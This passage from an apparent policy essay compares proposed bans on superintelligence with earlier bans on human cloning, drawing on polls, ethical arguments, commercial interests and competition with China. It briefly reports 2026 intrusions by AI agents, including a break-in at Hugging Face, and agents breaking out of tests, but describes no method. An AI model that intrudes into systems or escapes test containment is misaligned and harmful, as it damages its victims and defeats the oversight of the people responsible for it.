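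Training operations are also an imperfect measure of ability. Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing, so systems trained at a fixed threshold would become more capable each year. Ball attributed the progress that changed his mind partly to models that use more computing power while they answer a question, which a count of training operations leaves out. The bill would have the secretary of the new department adjust the threshold every year. This may be the only way to keep it relevant, but the boundary of a crime with a 20-year sentence would then depend on an official's annual judgement.

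The pause in the American bill is closer to the German and Canadian bans on creating cloned embryos than to the British Act of 2001. Sponsors of a superintelligence ban do not know what the last step is, so they have to forbid useful work at some earlier point.

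## Moral agreement and what it rested on

Legislators who wanted to ban reproductive cloning faced almost no opposition. Catholic bishops, secular biologists and fertility doctors all opposed the practice, though for different reasons. In a February 2001 Time/CNN poll of 1,016 Americans, 90 per cent thought cloning human beings was a bad idea. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Detailed Survey Results* lists their main reasons: religious belief (34 per cent), interference with human individuality (22 per cent), fear of uses such as breeding a superior race (22 per cent) and the danger of the technology (14 per cent).

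Scientists started from the danger, which the public put last.

### Danger to the child

Early in 2001, two fertility specialists, Severino Antinori and Panos Zavos, announced that they would clone babies within a year. Rudolf Jaenisch, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Ian Wilmut, who had led the team that made Dolly, replied in the journal Science with *Don't Clone Humans!* (Jaenisch and Wilmut, 2001). They wrote that, at best, a few per cent of cloned animal embryos survived to birth, and many of those died soon afterwards. They saw no reason to expect better results in humans. They also had social and ethical reasons for never copying a person, but they based their argument on the animal results. Wilmut said that human cloning would be "extremely cruel" to the women and the children (Meek, 2001, *Dolly's 'dad' says no to human cloning*).

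Later results in animals mostly supported the safety concerns about cloning. The New Atlantis' *Ethics, Recent Developments, and the Case for Action* reports that in 2010 only 1 to 3 per cent of transferred cloned animal embryos led to a live birth. In studies of cloned cattle, the share of calves with defects ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, with a median of 44 per cent.

A safety argument against cloning holds only while cloning is dangerous. Jaenisch expected the danger to last. He told MIT Technology Review that cloning skips basic biological processes, and that this was a more fundamental problem than the technical hurdles of early IVF. But some species have turned out to be easier to clone than others. *Insights from one thousand cloned dogs* reports a fairly low number of abnormalities, and no sign that dogs born healthy die young because they are clones.

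There is also a philosophical objection, which applies even while cloning is dangerous. Suppose a cloned girl is born with a weak heart. Any other method would have produced a different child, so if her life is worth living, the doctor has not made her worse off. John Robertson, a law professor at the University of Texas, used this reasoning to defend new reproductive techniques in general. It is a poor defence of cloning as it stood in 2001, because it does not cover the harm to a woman who miscarries several times or to a baby who lives for two days. Most people would also blame a doctor who knowingly brought about a series of sick children, even if he had made none of them worse off.

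### Repugnance

Leon Kass, a bioethicist who had opposed cloning since the 1960s, thought that talk of safety missed what people felt. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1997), he described people recoiling from the idea of a woman giving birth to a copy of herself, or of parents ordering a replacement for a dead child. Most of them could not say why, and Kass did not think they needed to, because he believed that repugnance in such cases expresses a wisdom people cannot fully put into words. He compared it to the horror of incest between father and daughter, which hardly anyone can fully explain, and wrote that we would distrust a person who reduced that horror to the genetic risks of inbreeding.

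He was right about how people reacted. PricewaterhouseCoopers surveyed 2,580 Canadians in March 2000 and found about 90 per cent opposed to copying a human being. When they explained their opposition, about 42 per cent called it "simply unacceptable" and just under 22 per cent said it was too dangerous, with unknown consequences. *The Ethics of Stem Cell-Based Embryo-Like Structures* reports a similar, more recent reaction in Dutch focus groups that were supposed to discuss laboratory research on artificial embryo models. The participants kept raising the possibility of making babies from the models, and agreed in rejecting it. They mentioned cloning and eugenics but left their reasons largely unstated.

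Kass conceded that "revulsion is not an argument", and that people now calmly accept some things that once disgusted them. Many white Americans once felt just as sure of their disgust at interracial marriage. Kass offered no way to tell wise disgust from prejudice, and his own record shows why he needed one. In 1971, he published a medical journal article asking whether IVF was an unethical experiment on the unborn, as the law professor Judith Daar notes in *The Prospect of Human Cloning* (2003). Gallup reports that Americans now widely regard IVF as morally acceptable. Kass could reply that they were wrong to get used to it, but he would then need a reason to give someone who feels no disgust, as does a legislator who proposes prison terms for cloning.

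### Dignity and individuality

Kass later chaired President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics, whose members tried to supply the reasons. In July 2002, they agreed unanimously that cloning to produce children was immoral as well as unsafe. They split over research cloning, as the delegates at the United Nations did. Daar lists the five concerns in their report: the child's identity, the manufacture of children, a new eugenics, troubled family relations, and effects on society.

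The concern about identity is that a cloned child would grow up knowing how a person with her genes had already turned out. If her parents cloned a pianist, they would presumably expect her to play. The concern about manufacture is that her parents would have chosen all her genes, as a customer chooses a product, when parents ought to accept the child they get. Another concern is that cloning would confuse family relations. A man who raised his own clone would be the boy's father and, genetically, his twin. These concerns are behind the phrase "contrary to human dignity" in the UNESCO declaration of 1997.

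Identical twins are the obvious difficulty for this argument, because they share their genes and nobody thinks that either of them lacks dignity or individuality. In the 2001 Time/CNN poll, 74 per cent said that the clone of a dead person would not have the same personality, and only 10 per cent thought that it would. A defender of the argument can answer that twins start life together, so neither has to live up to the other, and that nobody chose their genes. Those differences are real, but they make the harm depend on how the parents behave, and plenty of parents of ordinary children also have fixed ideas of what their child should become. Daar argues that nearly all the objections other than safety assume that ordinary conception is free of the same harms. If it is wrong to bring someone into the world to satisfy her parents' wishes, many ordinary conceptions are wrong too.

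### Eugenics

Cloning entered public debate in the 1960s as a proposal for improving the human race. In 1966, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg suggested that it could preserve superior genes that sexual reproduction would scatter. After Dolly, people mostly feared this use of cloning. In February 1998, the Canadian polling firm Angus Reid asked 1,000 adults whether they feared that people who wanted to create a master race would misuse cloning, and 73 per cent said they did. In the Time/CNN poll of 2001, only 6 per cent of Americans thought that creating genetically superior people would justify making a clone.

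Cloning would be a poor tool for a tyrant, however, because it copies an existing person without improving on them. The law professor George Annas, who later proposed an international treaty against cloning, said in Time's *Cloning* that there were better ways to form an elite military unit than to clone its members and wait 20 years. He added that in the United States the private market could bring about the nightmare without a government. Parents might pay for the genes of an athlete or a mathematician. The editors of The New Atlantis think cloning might tempt such parents more than genetic engineering would, since they could pick a clever person without knowing which genes make someone clever.

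Some philosophers, including John Harris and Julian Savulescu, are untroubled by this because they distinguish parents choosing for their own children from a state deciding who may have children. People who accept that distinction have little reason to fear eugenic cloning unless it becomes common, which hardly anyone expected.

### Religious objections

In a poll taken in the month of the Dolly announcement, 74 per cent of 1,005 American adults said that human cloning was against God's will (CNN/Time, *America*, 1997). Catholic, Muslim and conservative Protestant authorities condemned it because they believed that children should come from a man and a woman and that people should not manufacture life. Jewish, Hindu and more liberal Protestant thinkers were generally cautious but did not rule it out. Protestant theologians had divided over the question a generation earlier. Paul Ramsey warned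 that cloning would turn having children into a search for the best product, while Joseph Fletcher welcomed it as an escape from genetic chance.

Opposition to reproductive cloning was not confined to religious people, so a ban had little need to rest on a religious objection, which does not persuade people outside the religion and which many voters dislike seeing written into criminal law. Jones and Carroll (2001), in *Americans Oppose Idea of Human Cloning*, found that more than 80 per cent of both religious and non-religious Americans were opposed. The same poll found a wide gap between more and less religious respondents over cloning animals, which most of the less religious would have allowed.

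### Thirty years of polls

The poll results below come from Gallup and from the Center for Genetics and Society, which collected other firms' polls along with the question wording. The polls sampled adults in the United States, except the Harris poll, which was conducted in Britain.

| Date | Poll | Question | Against | For |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1993 | Time/CNN, 500 people | Is cloning morally wrong? | 58% | 31% |
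| February 1997 | CNN/Time, 1,005 people | Is cloning humans morally unacceptable? | 89% | Not listed |
| February 1997 | ABC, 1,122 people | If it becomes possible, should cloning of humans be allowed? | 87% | 10% |
| March 1997 | Harris, Britain | Never allow it and stop all research; or allow it once possible? | 72% | 4% |
| May 2001 | Gallup | Is cloning humans morally acceptable or wrong? | 88% | 7% |
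| May 2018 | Gallup | Same | 81% | 16% |
| May 2026 | Gallup, 1,001 people | Same | 86% | 9% |

In the Harris poll, another 19 per cent chose a middle option, which was to continue research under strict controls and decide later.

Gallup has asked about the morality of cloning humans nearly every May since 2001, telling people to answer regardless of whether they think it should be legal. Acceptance has stayed within a narrow range. It was highest in 2018, in the first poll after Chinese scientists announced that they had cloned monkeys, but it had been 14 per cent the year before and fell to 12 per cent the year after. Gallup's *Values and Beliefs* (2026) gives a margin of error of four points, so the 2026 result cannot be distinguished from the 2001 result. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* still ranks cloning humans among the two least accepted of 20 practices,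 along with extramarital affairs, and Republicans and Democrats hardly differ on it.

Pollsters got nearly the same answer however they asked about cloned children, but answers about research cloning depended heavily on the wording. In November 2001, Gallup described cloning that was not meant to produce a birth but might help find treatments for diseases, and 54 per cent approved. Six months later it asked about "cloning of human embryos" for medical research, and only 34 per cent approved. Campaigners took advantage of this. In April 2002, a coalition of patients and scientists announced that 68 per cent of Americans wanted the government to allow the research, after its pollsters had read respondents a list of diseases. A rival group, polling the same week, told people that the research would destroy embryos and that scientists could use adult stem cells, and 59 per cent sided against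 it.

### If cloning became safe

The members of President Clinton's bioethics commission had agreed only that cloning was dangerous, and other expert bodies also tied their opposition to safety. In 2002, the National Academy of Sciences called for a legal ban on reproductive cloning, to be reviewed within five years if there was new evidence that cloning was safe and a broad national debate favoured a review. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine, many of whose members could have earned money from cloning, called it unacceptable as long as its safety was uncertain, the ethical questions needed more study, and infertile couples had alternatives.

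If cloning became safe, the experts' agreement would probably be the first to end. Robertson argued that the freedom to have children should cover cloning when a couple has no other way to raise a child genetically related to one of them, for instance because the man produces no sperm. Daar goes further, concluding that neither a concern for overall welfare nor a morality of duties would justify a ban on safe cloning, and that such a ban would violate a constitutional right in the United States. Most philosophers who judge actions by their results think cloning is wrong while it is dangerous but would stop objecting once it was safe enough. The New Atlantis editors, who want a permanent ban, worry about this, so they focus on arguments that don't depend on safety.

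The general public's opposition might last longer. Pew Research Center's *Cloning Opposed, Stem Cell Research Narrowly Supported* (2002) reports that, of 2,002 American adults polled in February and March 2002, 77 per cent opposed scientific experimentation on the cloning of human beings and 17 per cent favoured it. Asked to choose a reason, 72 per cent of the opponents said cloning was morally wrong, and 19 per cent said the science was not yet safe enough but could be.

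If everyone who gave the safety answer changed sides once cloning was safe, support would rise from 17 to about 32 per cent, and roughly 62 per cent would still be opposed. Among people without a religion, however, opinion would shift from 56 to 33 against to about 51 to 38 in favour. White evangelical Protestants would remain opposed by more than four to one. Nearly universal agreement would become a religious divide much like the one over embryo research.

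This is a rough estimate. The question was about experiments, which may have made some people think of medical research, though *Americans Register Strong Feelings on Cloning Issue* (Lyons, 2004) found that most respondents take "cloning humans" to mean producing a person. The choice of reasons was also artificial, since many people think cloning is morally wrong because it would hurt children. Daar points out that the public first heard of IVF and artificial insemination when doctors reported success in humans, and disapproval faded as the methods proved safe. The public first heard of human cloning as a possibility. The steady 86 or 88 per cent shows how people feel about an imagined child, and seeing a real, healthy one could change many minds.

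### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) sets two conditions for lifting a ban on superintelligence: scientific consensus and public support. Its structure is like that of the expert case against cloning, in which the National Academy set much the same conditions for reconsidering the cloning ban.

The statement's supporters are a varied group. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists among the first signatories:

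- the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell
- Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff
- the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck
- Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, and Richard Branson
- Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI, and the evangelical leaders Walter Kim and Johnnie Moore
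- Prince Harry and the actor Stephen Fry

Like the opponents of cloning, signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence have reached the same conclusion for different reasons. Russell denies that the statement is a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and regards it as a demand for adequate safety measures. Bengio writes about how to advance safely toward superintelligence, so he apparently thinks people might one day build it. Fry sees no need to build it at all. Moore calls creating superintelligent machines immoral as well as dangerous. If researchers found a reliable way to control a superintelligence, that would answer Russell's objection but not Moore's moral one.

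The institute released a poll of Americans with the statement. In it, 64 per cent of respondents thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73 per cent wanted robust regulation of AI, and 5 per cent supported the present state of unregulated development. Hardin's announcement does not include the questions or the sample size. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, summed up the poll by claiming that 95 per cent of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence, apparently by subtracting the 5 per cent from 100. But a person can dislike unregulated development and still want companies to build superintelligence under good rules. The question closest to a ban was the one that drew 64 per cent support.

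That is still a clear majority, though well short of the nearly 90 per cent who opposed cloning people. The respondents were also agreeing to a prohibition with a safety condition, whereas only a fifth of the opponents of cloning in the 2002 survey objected on safety grounds. The campaign groups' polls of April 2002 also suggest that the number might be very different if a pollster mentioned cures for cancer, or extinction, before asking about superintelligence.

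No one defended reproductive cloning in the United Nations talks. But the British government and experts such as Dean Ball reject a ban on superintelligence, and the Trump administration has ruled out even compulsory licences for new models.

### What people stood to lose

Opponents of a ban on superintelligence can point to a large benefit that many people want, which the defenders of cloning could not. In the 2001 Time/CNN poll, pollsters asked Americans whether each of seven reasons justified creating a human clone. The most popular reason, producing organs that could save other people's lives, persuaded only 28 per cent. Helping infertile couples persuaded 20 per cent, and giving grieving parents a copy of a dead child persuaded 10 per cent. Just 5 per cent said they would clone themselves. A ban on reproductive cloning therefore took away something that few people wanted for themselves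 or for others.

Advanced AI appeals even to people who want to prohibit superintelligence. Bengio says in his comment on the statement that frontier AI could solve major global challenges. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, acknowledges that many people want powerful AI tools for science and medicine. He distinguishes these tools from machines that surpass people in general, and would ban only the machines. Supporters of research cloning made a similar distinction when they told the public that it could have the cures without the cloned children, and a majority accepted that distinction in Gallup's November 2001 poll.

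The line was easier to defend for cloning. Nobody claimed that treating diabetes required the birth of a cloned baby, because the useful cells came from an embryo a few days old. With AI, the people who hope for most from superintelligence expect it to find the cures itself, because they think it would be a better scientist than any human. Aguirre and Tegmark believe that narrower tools can deliver most of the benefit. The public would lose little from a ban if they are right, but if they are wrong, a ban would deny sick people treatments they might otherwise have had, and the 64 per cent might shrink once voters understood that. No one can yet settle this, because it depends on what systems that do not exist could do.

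The public has also learned about AI differently from cloning. Daar's comparison with IVF suggests that people view a technology more favorably when they hear of its successes first. People came across the idea of cloned human beings in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* and films about copies of Hitler. Millions already use AI for work or companionship, and they will encounter superintelligence as a stronger version of a familiar product.

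### Dolly and the intrusions of 2026

That fiction helps explain why a healthy lamb caused such alarm. *Cloning in the Popular Imagination* describes Dolly as a Rorschach test, in which people saw Frankenstein and their older fears about genetic engineering. Dolly injured nobody, but she showed that cloning worked in another species, and cloning a human was the obvious next step.

Polls suggest that Dolly the sheep changed opinion a good deal. Late in 1993, after American researchers had split human embryos in a laboratory, 58 per cent of people in the Time/CNN poll called cloning morally wrong and 75 per cent called it a bad thing. In February 1997, 89 per cent called human cloning morally unacceptable and 93 per cent called it a bad idea. Some of the difference may come from the wording, because the earlier questions did not mention humans, but a rise of about 30 points in moral condemnation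 is too large to be chance. Later events made no such difference. In August 2001, 87 per cent of Americans thought that human cloning should be illegal, and in January 2003, a week after Clonaid claimed that a cloned girl had been born, Gallup found 86 per cent.

The AI incidents of 2026 were in one way more serious than Dolly, because they did harm. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, the public learned of other intrusions by AI agents. The victims could complain and demand an investigation. But the systems were well short of superintelligence, and the intrusions did not show that it is possible, whereas Dolly showed that an adult mammal could be cloned.

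Legislators can also respond to an intrusion with measures other than a ban. If they are worried about AI agents that break out of tests, they can require stronger isolation, outside inspection or compensation for victims without addressing superintelligence. The British government has moved in that direction by rejecting the ban while it considers narrower national security measures. Legislators had no such middle course on cloning in 1997, because nobody wanted a safer way to make cloned children.

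It is unclear whether the intrusions influenced legislators. The American and British bills both came within two months of the break-in at Hugging Face, and the British one lists hacking among its precursors. But campaigners had been calling for a prohibition since at least the previous October, and in Bloomington Dave Rollo's main worry was automated AI research. The intrusions may have brought the bills more attention and sponsors without being the reason anyone wrote them.

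The evidence on public opinion is even weaker. The Future of Life Institute's poll found 64 per cent support for a prohibition, but it came out nine months before the break-in. Only a poll taken after the incidents, asking a similar sample the same question, could show whether they had an effect like Dolly's.

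## Commercial stakes and competition between states

Banning reproductive cloning cost almost nobody any money. Around 2001, those promising cloned children were two fertility doctors, a company with ties to a UFO religion and a physicist from Chicago. No established company had joined them, and no army is known to have wanted clones.

### Who wanted to sell or buy a cloned child

Scientific American's *Reproductive Cloning* assessed the would-be cloners after a conference in August 2001. It judged Panos Zavos and Severino Antinori credible because both had long experience of fertility treatment and access to couples who might be interested. Brigitte Boisselier, who ran Clonaid, claimed to have hundreds of women willing to give eggs. Richard Seed had attracted a skilled reproductive scientist from China but seemed to lack everything else he needed. Zavos broke off his partnership with Antinori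 after about a year, saying that Antinori had "no clones, no laboratory, no patients and no doctors to help him", according to Progress Educational Trust's *New clone claim*.

Most of the customers for human cloning were hypothetical. GMWatch's *CLONAID aims at a million customers* (2000) reports that Clonaid expected more than a million. The 2001 Time/CNN poll gave that figure some support, since 5 per cent of Americans, equivalent to about ten million adults, said they would clone themselves. But saying yes to a pollster requires no commitment. In 2002, Zavos said that he had approved twelve couples, which is probably a better guide to how many people would have signed up for a dangerous procedure that nobody had yet performed.

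Zavos presented cloning as the only choice left to couples after artificial insemination and IVF had failed, according to *US scientist expects to clone human embryo within one month*. Few couples were in that position. Since the early 1990s, doctors had been able to inject a single sperm into an egg, which allowed many men with very few sperm to become fathers. If one partner had no sperm or eggs, the couple could use a donor's. Compared with using a donor, cloning would have added only a genetic link to the infertile partner.

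Fertility clinics did not campaign for reproductive cloning. An interviewee told PBS that a series of fertility doctors had refused invitations to testify at American hearings on cloning because they ran profitable businesses and had no reason to seek publicity. Some of them might have offered cloning if it had become safe, but they were not willing to defend it in public before then.

Biotechnology companies went further and supported restrictions. On the day Dolly was announced, their American trade association, the Biotechnology Industry Organization (BIO), opposed cloning a human being. In June 1997, its president, Carl Feldbaum, said the industry would honour an indefinite moratorium but warned that a law would need "great precision" to avoid stopping medical research. In a later letter to President Bush, BIO argued that ending the moratorium too soon risked a public backlash against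 responsible biotechnology.

The biotechnology industry wanted reproductive cloning banned partly because it hoped to earn money from research cloning. Okarma (2001), in *Human Cloning Ban*, told a House subcommittee that nuclear transfer was one of three patented core technologies at Geron, the Californian company he ran. Geron hoped to use it to grow heart muscle and nerve cells for patients. He called reproductive cloning repugnant and asked Congress to pass a bill that banned only that, and to reject Dave Weldon's rival bill, which would have ended Geron's research. BIO's *Reproductive Cloning Ban Would Allow Medical Research to Advance* makes the same argument against Sam Brownback's bill in the Senate.

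A ban on reproductive cloning would not have cost Geron any product it planned to sell. The AI companies with comparable technology and patents, however, want to build superintelligence. Companies that sell narrower AI tools might one day support a ban on superintelligence, as BIO supported a ban on reproductive cloning, if they came to fear that a disaster would turn the public against all AI.

### Cloned pets and livestock

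People pay for cloned animals. In 2004, an American company called Genetic Savings & Clone sold a cloned kitten for $50,000. It found few other customers and closed two years later. ViaGen, a Texas company, has lasted longer and charges about $50,000 to clone a dog or cat and about $85,000 to clone a horse. Polo players ride cloned ponies, and cattle breeders clone prize bulls.

Many owners clone a pet because they miss the one that died, and some people wanted to clone a child for the same reason. *Wired*'s cover story of February 2001 described a European businessman who was paying a scientist to copy his dead son. Demand might therefore have grown, even though there were few customers in 2001. Nobody could buy a cloned dog then either, because scientists did not clone one until 2005.

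The market for cloned pets grew partly because failed attempts have less serious consequences for a company when they involve animals. A company can use several surrogate dogs for each puppy and replace one that gets sick. A clinic that treated women this way would face lawsuits and criminal charges, even in a country with no law on cloning. Pet cloning has still remained a small luxury business, so legislators who banned cloning children were probably giving up an industry of about that size.

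### Countries that wanted research cloning

Governments in Britain, South Korea and Singapore hoped that research cloning would bring cures, patents and jobs. They banned reproductive cloning but refused to ban the creation of cloned embryos for research.

British ministers spoke openly about the commercial stakes. 4NI's *Government pledges cash for stem cell research* reports that Gordon Brown, then finance minister, wanted Britain to be "the world's number one centre for genetic and stem cell research". Both Houses of Parliament had voted by more than two to one for the measures that allowed research cloning under licence, according to Gardner and Watson's *A Patchwork of Laws*. In August 2004, Britain became the first country in Europe to approve a human cloning experiment, according to The Independent's *Laboratory to the world*.

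In March 2005, Brown set up a panel to write a ten-year plan. The UK Stem Cell Initiative's *Report & Recommendations* (2005) attributes Britain's strong position largely to "a supportive regulatory environment". The panel estimated that public and private bodies were already spending about £30 million a year on stem cells, and it asked for another £11 million to £74 million a year. It promised that "health and wealth gains" would be directly proportional to the extra investment, though no one could have known this.

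In 1994, South Korea's government started a plan for the state and industry to spend 15.5 trillion won, about $18 billion, on biotechnology over 14 years, according to UMass Amherst's *Brief Chronology, South Korean Stem Cell Case Study*. By 2002, nuclear transfer was a publicly funded national project.

Song (2006), in *The Rise and Fall of Embryonic Stem Cell Research in Korea*, gives a critic's account of how the country's law came about:

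1. In 2000, the science ministry appointed ten scientists and ten non-scientists, including philosophers and religious representatives, to advise it on cloning.
2. After thirteen meetings in seven months, the advisers recommended a ban on both reproductive and research cloning. They would have let scientists use spare embryos from IVF for the time being.
3. The science ministry disliked this advice and did not submit a bill. The health ministry took over and backed a bill close to what the advisers wanted.
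4. A former science minister introduced a rival bill that strongly supported embryo research.
5. At the end of 2003, parliament passed a compromise that was much closer to the rival bill. It allowed research cloning with a committee's approval.

Song calls this a victory for the growth-oriented science ministry and believes that officials shaped the law to protect Hwang Woo-suk, the cloning scientist whose results proved fraudulent. Before the fraud was exposed, the government named Hwang "Supreme Scientist" and gave him guards. After presenting his work abroad, he told Koreans that he had planted their flag in the heart of the United States. The government then announced a plan to make the country seventh in the world in biotechnology by 2010 and began raising research funds by 24 per cent a year, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Bioeconomy in South Korea, Again*.

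Singapore's diplomats and politicians gave different audiences different reasons for allowing research cloning. At the United Nations in 2002, its ambassador spoke about patients, citing 150 million people with diabetes, and did not mention jobs or investment (Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Speech by Perm Rep in New York on Singapore's Position on Cloning*, 2002). But when Singapore's parliament legalised research cloning, members praised the law for its economic benefits as well as the hope of cures, according to BioEdge's *Singapore legalises therapeutic cloning*.

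Reuters' *Singapore bans cloning* (2004) reports that Singapore's government had put at least $1.8 billion into life sciences and wanted fifteen world-class biotechnology companies by 2010. It had also recruited about fifty senior scientists, including Alan Colman, who had helped clone Dolly the sheep, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Singapore draw for top stem cell researchers*. The government still banned reproductive cloning, and public pressure persuaded it to double the proposed prison sentence from five years to ten.

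No company in Singapore was doing research cloning when the law passed. The government's bioethics advisers thought that existing cell lines and spare IVF embryos were enough for the time being, and that scientists should create embryos for research only in special cases. At the UN, Singapore still would not give up the option of research cloning, though it might never use it.

### How much the comparison can show

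The three countries banned the kind of cloning that nobody expected to profit from and protected the kind that might be profitable. This suggests that a pre-emptive ban is much harder to pass when a government expects to gain from the technology. It also shows that the expected gain need not be large, since Britain's £30 million a year was a tiny sum for a rich country.

But almost everyone thought it wrong to create a cloned child, while people disagreed about whether a five-day-old embryo deserves protection. Governments might therefore have allowed research cloning even if they had expected no profit from it. Britain's Parliament legalised embryo research in 1990, eight years before anyone isolated human embryonic stem cells. Its members settled the moral question before there was an industry to protect, and their decision later helped that industry grow.

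Germany and France both banned research cloning despite their large drug industries, which suggests that economic interest does not always decide policy. Germany's strict embryo law also reflects the memory of Nazi medicine.

South Korea gives the best evidence that money mattered. It considered a total ban and a partial one within three years, and the ministry responsible for economic growth helped defeat the total ban. But Song opposed the research, and members of parliament may have believed it would produce cures.

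Bans on reproductive cloning passed easily when moral opposition was nearly unanimous and almost no money was at stake. Several governments refused to ban research cloning, because people disagreed about its morality and those governments saw a chance of profit. Superintelligence is more like research cloning in both the moral disagreement and the potential profit.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem with regulating new technologies. Early on, governments could control a technology easily, but they do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies, workers and customers depend on it, and changing it has become slow and expensive. His usual example was the car. A Victorian government could easily have limited cars, but nobody then could have foreseen what they would do to cities.

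Singapore's ambassador told the UN a story that illustrates the early half of the dilemma. In the 17th century, doctors tried giving patients animal blood, and authorities in France and England banned transfusion. The ban was easy to impose because few doctors performed transfusions. But the authorities could not tell whether transfusion was bad in itself or only badly done, and nobody discovered blood groups until 1900. The ambassador was arguing against closing off research cloning. The story also shows that an early ban need not be permanent, though not how many patients died while doctors waited.

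Legislators largely avoided having to choose between banning reproductive cloning before its dangers were clear and waiting until it was hard to control. Animal experiments had already shown the physical dangers, and most voters objected to cloned children regardless of the experiments. Research cloning, however, became difficult to control within a few years because governments had built laboratories, hired scientists and made promises to patients.

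Superintelligence does not fit neatly into either stage of Collingridge's dilemma. Nobody has built it and its effects are unknown, but regulating it is already difficult because the companies that would build it have hundreds of millions of users. Collingridge advised choosing technologies that people could correct later. People who fear losing control of superintelligence think there would be no later chance to correct it. If they are right, the dilemma is a reason to act early, though they still have to persuade others of a danger that nobody has observed.

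### What AI companies would lose

In an online debate about an indefinite pause on AI, one participant suggested that a strong taboo might be enough to stop development without a world government to enforce a ban. He cited human cloning, asking how many clones had ever been born. His opponent replied that several well-funded companies were already trying to build artificial general intelligence, and he thought no such effort had ever existed for human cloning. He added that the rewards from AI would be larger and come sooner, and that AI chips were also used for things nobody wants to ban, such as video games.

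He also guessed that cloning one person might cost tens of millions of dollars, whereas training a generally intelligent AI might eventually cost only about $1 million. Both figures are speculative, and pet cloning suggests that the price of a clone falls once the procedure works. His stronger point was that anyone who has a trained AI system can copy it, whereas every clone needs an egg, a womb and nine months. The first participant replied that a government would need to restrict only large concentrations of chips, at least at first, and that people might come to feel disgust at AI when robots took their jobs.

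The objection about money has grown stronger since then. OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) had passed $40 billion by mid-August 2026, according to The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) gives a higher figure for Anthropic, though from a single unnamed source. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, much of it for AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. That is more than ten thousand times what Britain was spending on stem cells in 2005.

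In August 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others committed more than $100 million to Leading the Future, a group of political committees that opposes strict AI laws. Nobody raised a comparable sum to keep reproductive cloning legal.

AI companies' current revenue comes from systems that fall short of superintelligence, so a ban on superintelligence alone would not necessarily take it away. But investors would lose the larger profits they expect later. How hard companies would fight a ban therefore depends on which systems it covers. The pause in the bill by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would stop companies from modifying many products they sell now.

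### Competition with China

No government argued that it had to allow cloned children because a rival might produce them first, but many people make that argument about AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research organisation, warned that a ban would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute pointed to Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had announced a plan to reach superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion of investment.

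The Trump administration largely shares this view. President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight, and the risk that China would continue while the United States slowed down is one of the main arguments against strict rules, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Sanders replied that Ronald Reagan had negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, and that the United States could do something similar with China. After a summit in September 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, but neither agreed to slow down.

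Competition also affected research cloning, on a much smaller scale. Gardner and Watson wrote that countries allowing research cloning often thought it "great news" that the United States was lagging behind. They considered this short-sighted, because patients everywhere would lose if American scientists could not take part.

### Valuable technologies that people did not pursue

Competition and profit do not always win. At AI Impacts, the research group where Katja Grace works, Jeffrey Heninger studied three technologies that could have created great value but that people avoided or adopted slowly. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, summarises the cases:

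- Geoengineering means deliberately cooling the planet, for instance by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. It might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. Opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented most research.
- Nuclear power spread widely from the 1950s, but Italy banned it, and American safety rules made plants about ten times as expensive to build. Some countries lose tens of billions of dollars a year by not using more of it.
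- In human challenge trials, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but nobody ran one until regulators had approved several vaccines.

Korzekwa thinks social norms explain much of the restraint, especially when regulators backed them. A drug company that broke the rules by infecting volunteers might not have survived. Regulators also had little reason to take risks, since people blame them for approving something harmful but seldom for blocking something useful.

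Korzekwa's biggest doubt is whether anybody was really tempted. The value to society was enormous, but most of it would have gone to people other than those paying. Pfizer would not have earned much more by delivering its vaccine a month earlier, and no company can charge the world for a cooler climate. So the temptation might have been closer to $10 billion than $1 trillion. Korzekwa expects AI companies to keep more of the value they create, and their revenues since he wrote support this.

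These cases are better evidence than reproductive cloning that people can give up something valuable, but the restraint was often partial. Korzekwa observes that social norms tend to be local, and that building nuclear plants is much more acceptable in France than in Italy. Two nuclear plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, so partial restraint still reduces the danger. If a single superintelligence could threaten everyone, partial restraint might only change which country built it.

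A taboo among scientists can also end quickly. Few climate scientists wrote about geoengineering until 2006, when Paul Crutzen, a leading atmospheric chemist, published an influential paper on it. Within two years, the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold. Korzekwa doubts that AI researchers could create such a taboo now, since many have already built careers in the field.

### When a moratorium would serve a state's own interest

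Critics of a moratorium usually describe competition between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma. Both would be better off if both stopped, but each does better by continuing, whatever the other does. Roussel and colleagues use game theory to show that this is only one possibility, and that if losing control of a superintelligence would be bad enough, each state would be better off pausing as long as its rival paused too.

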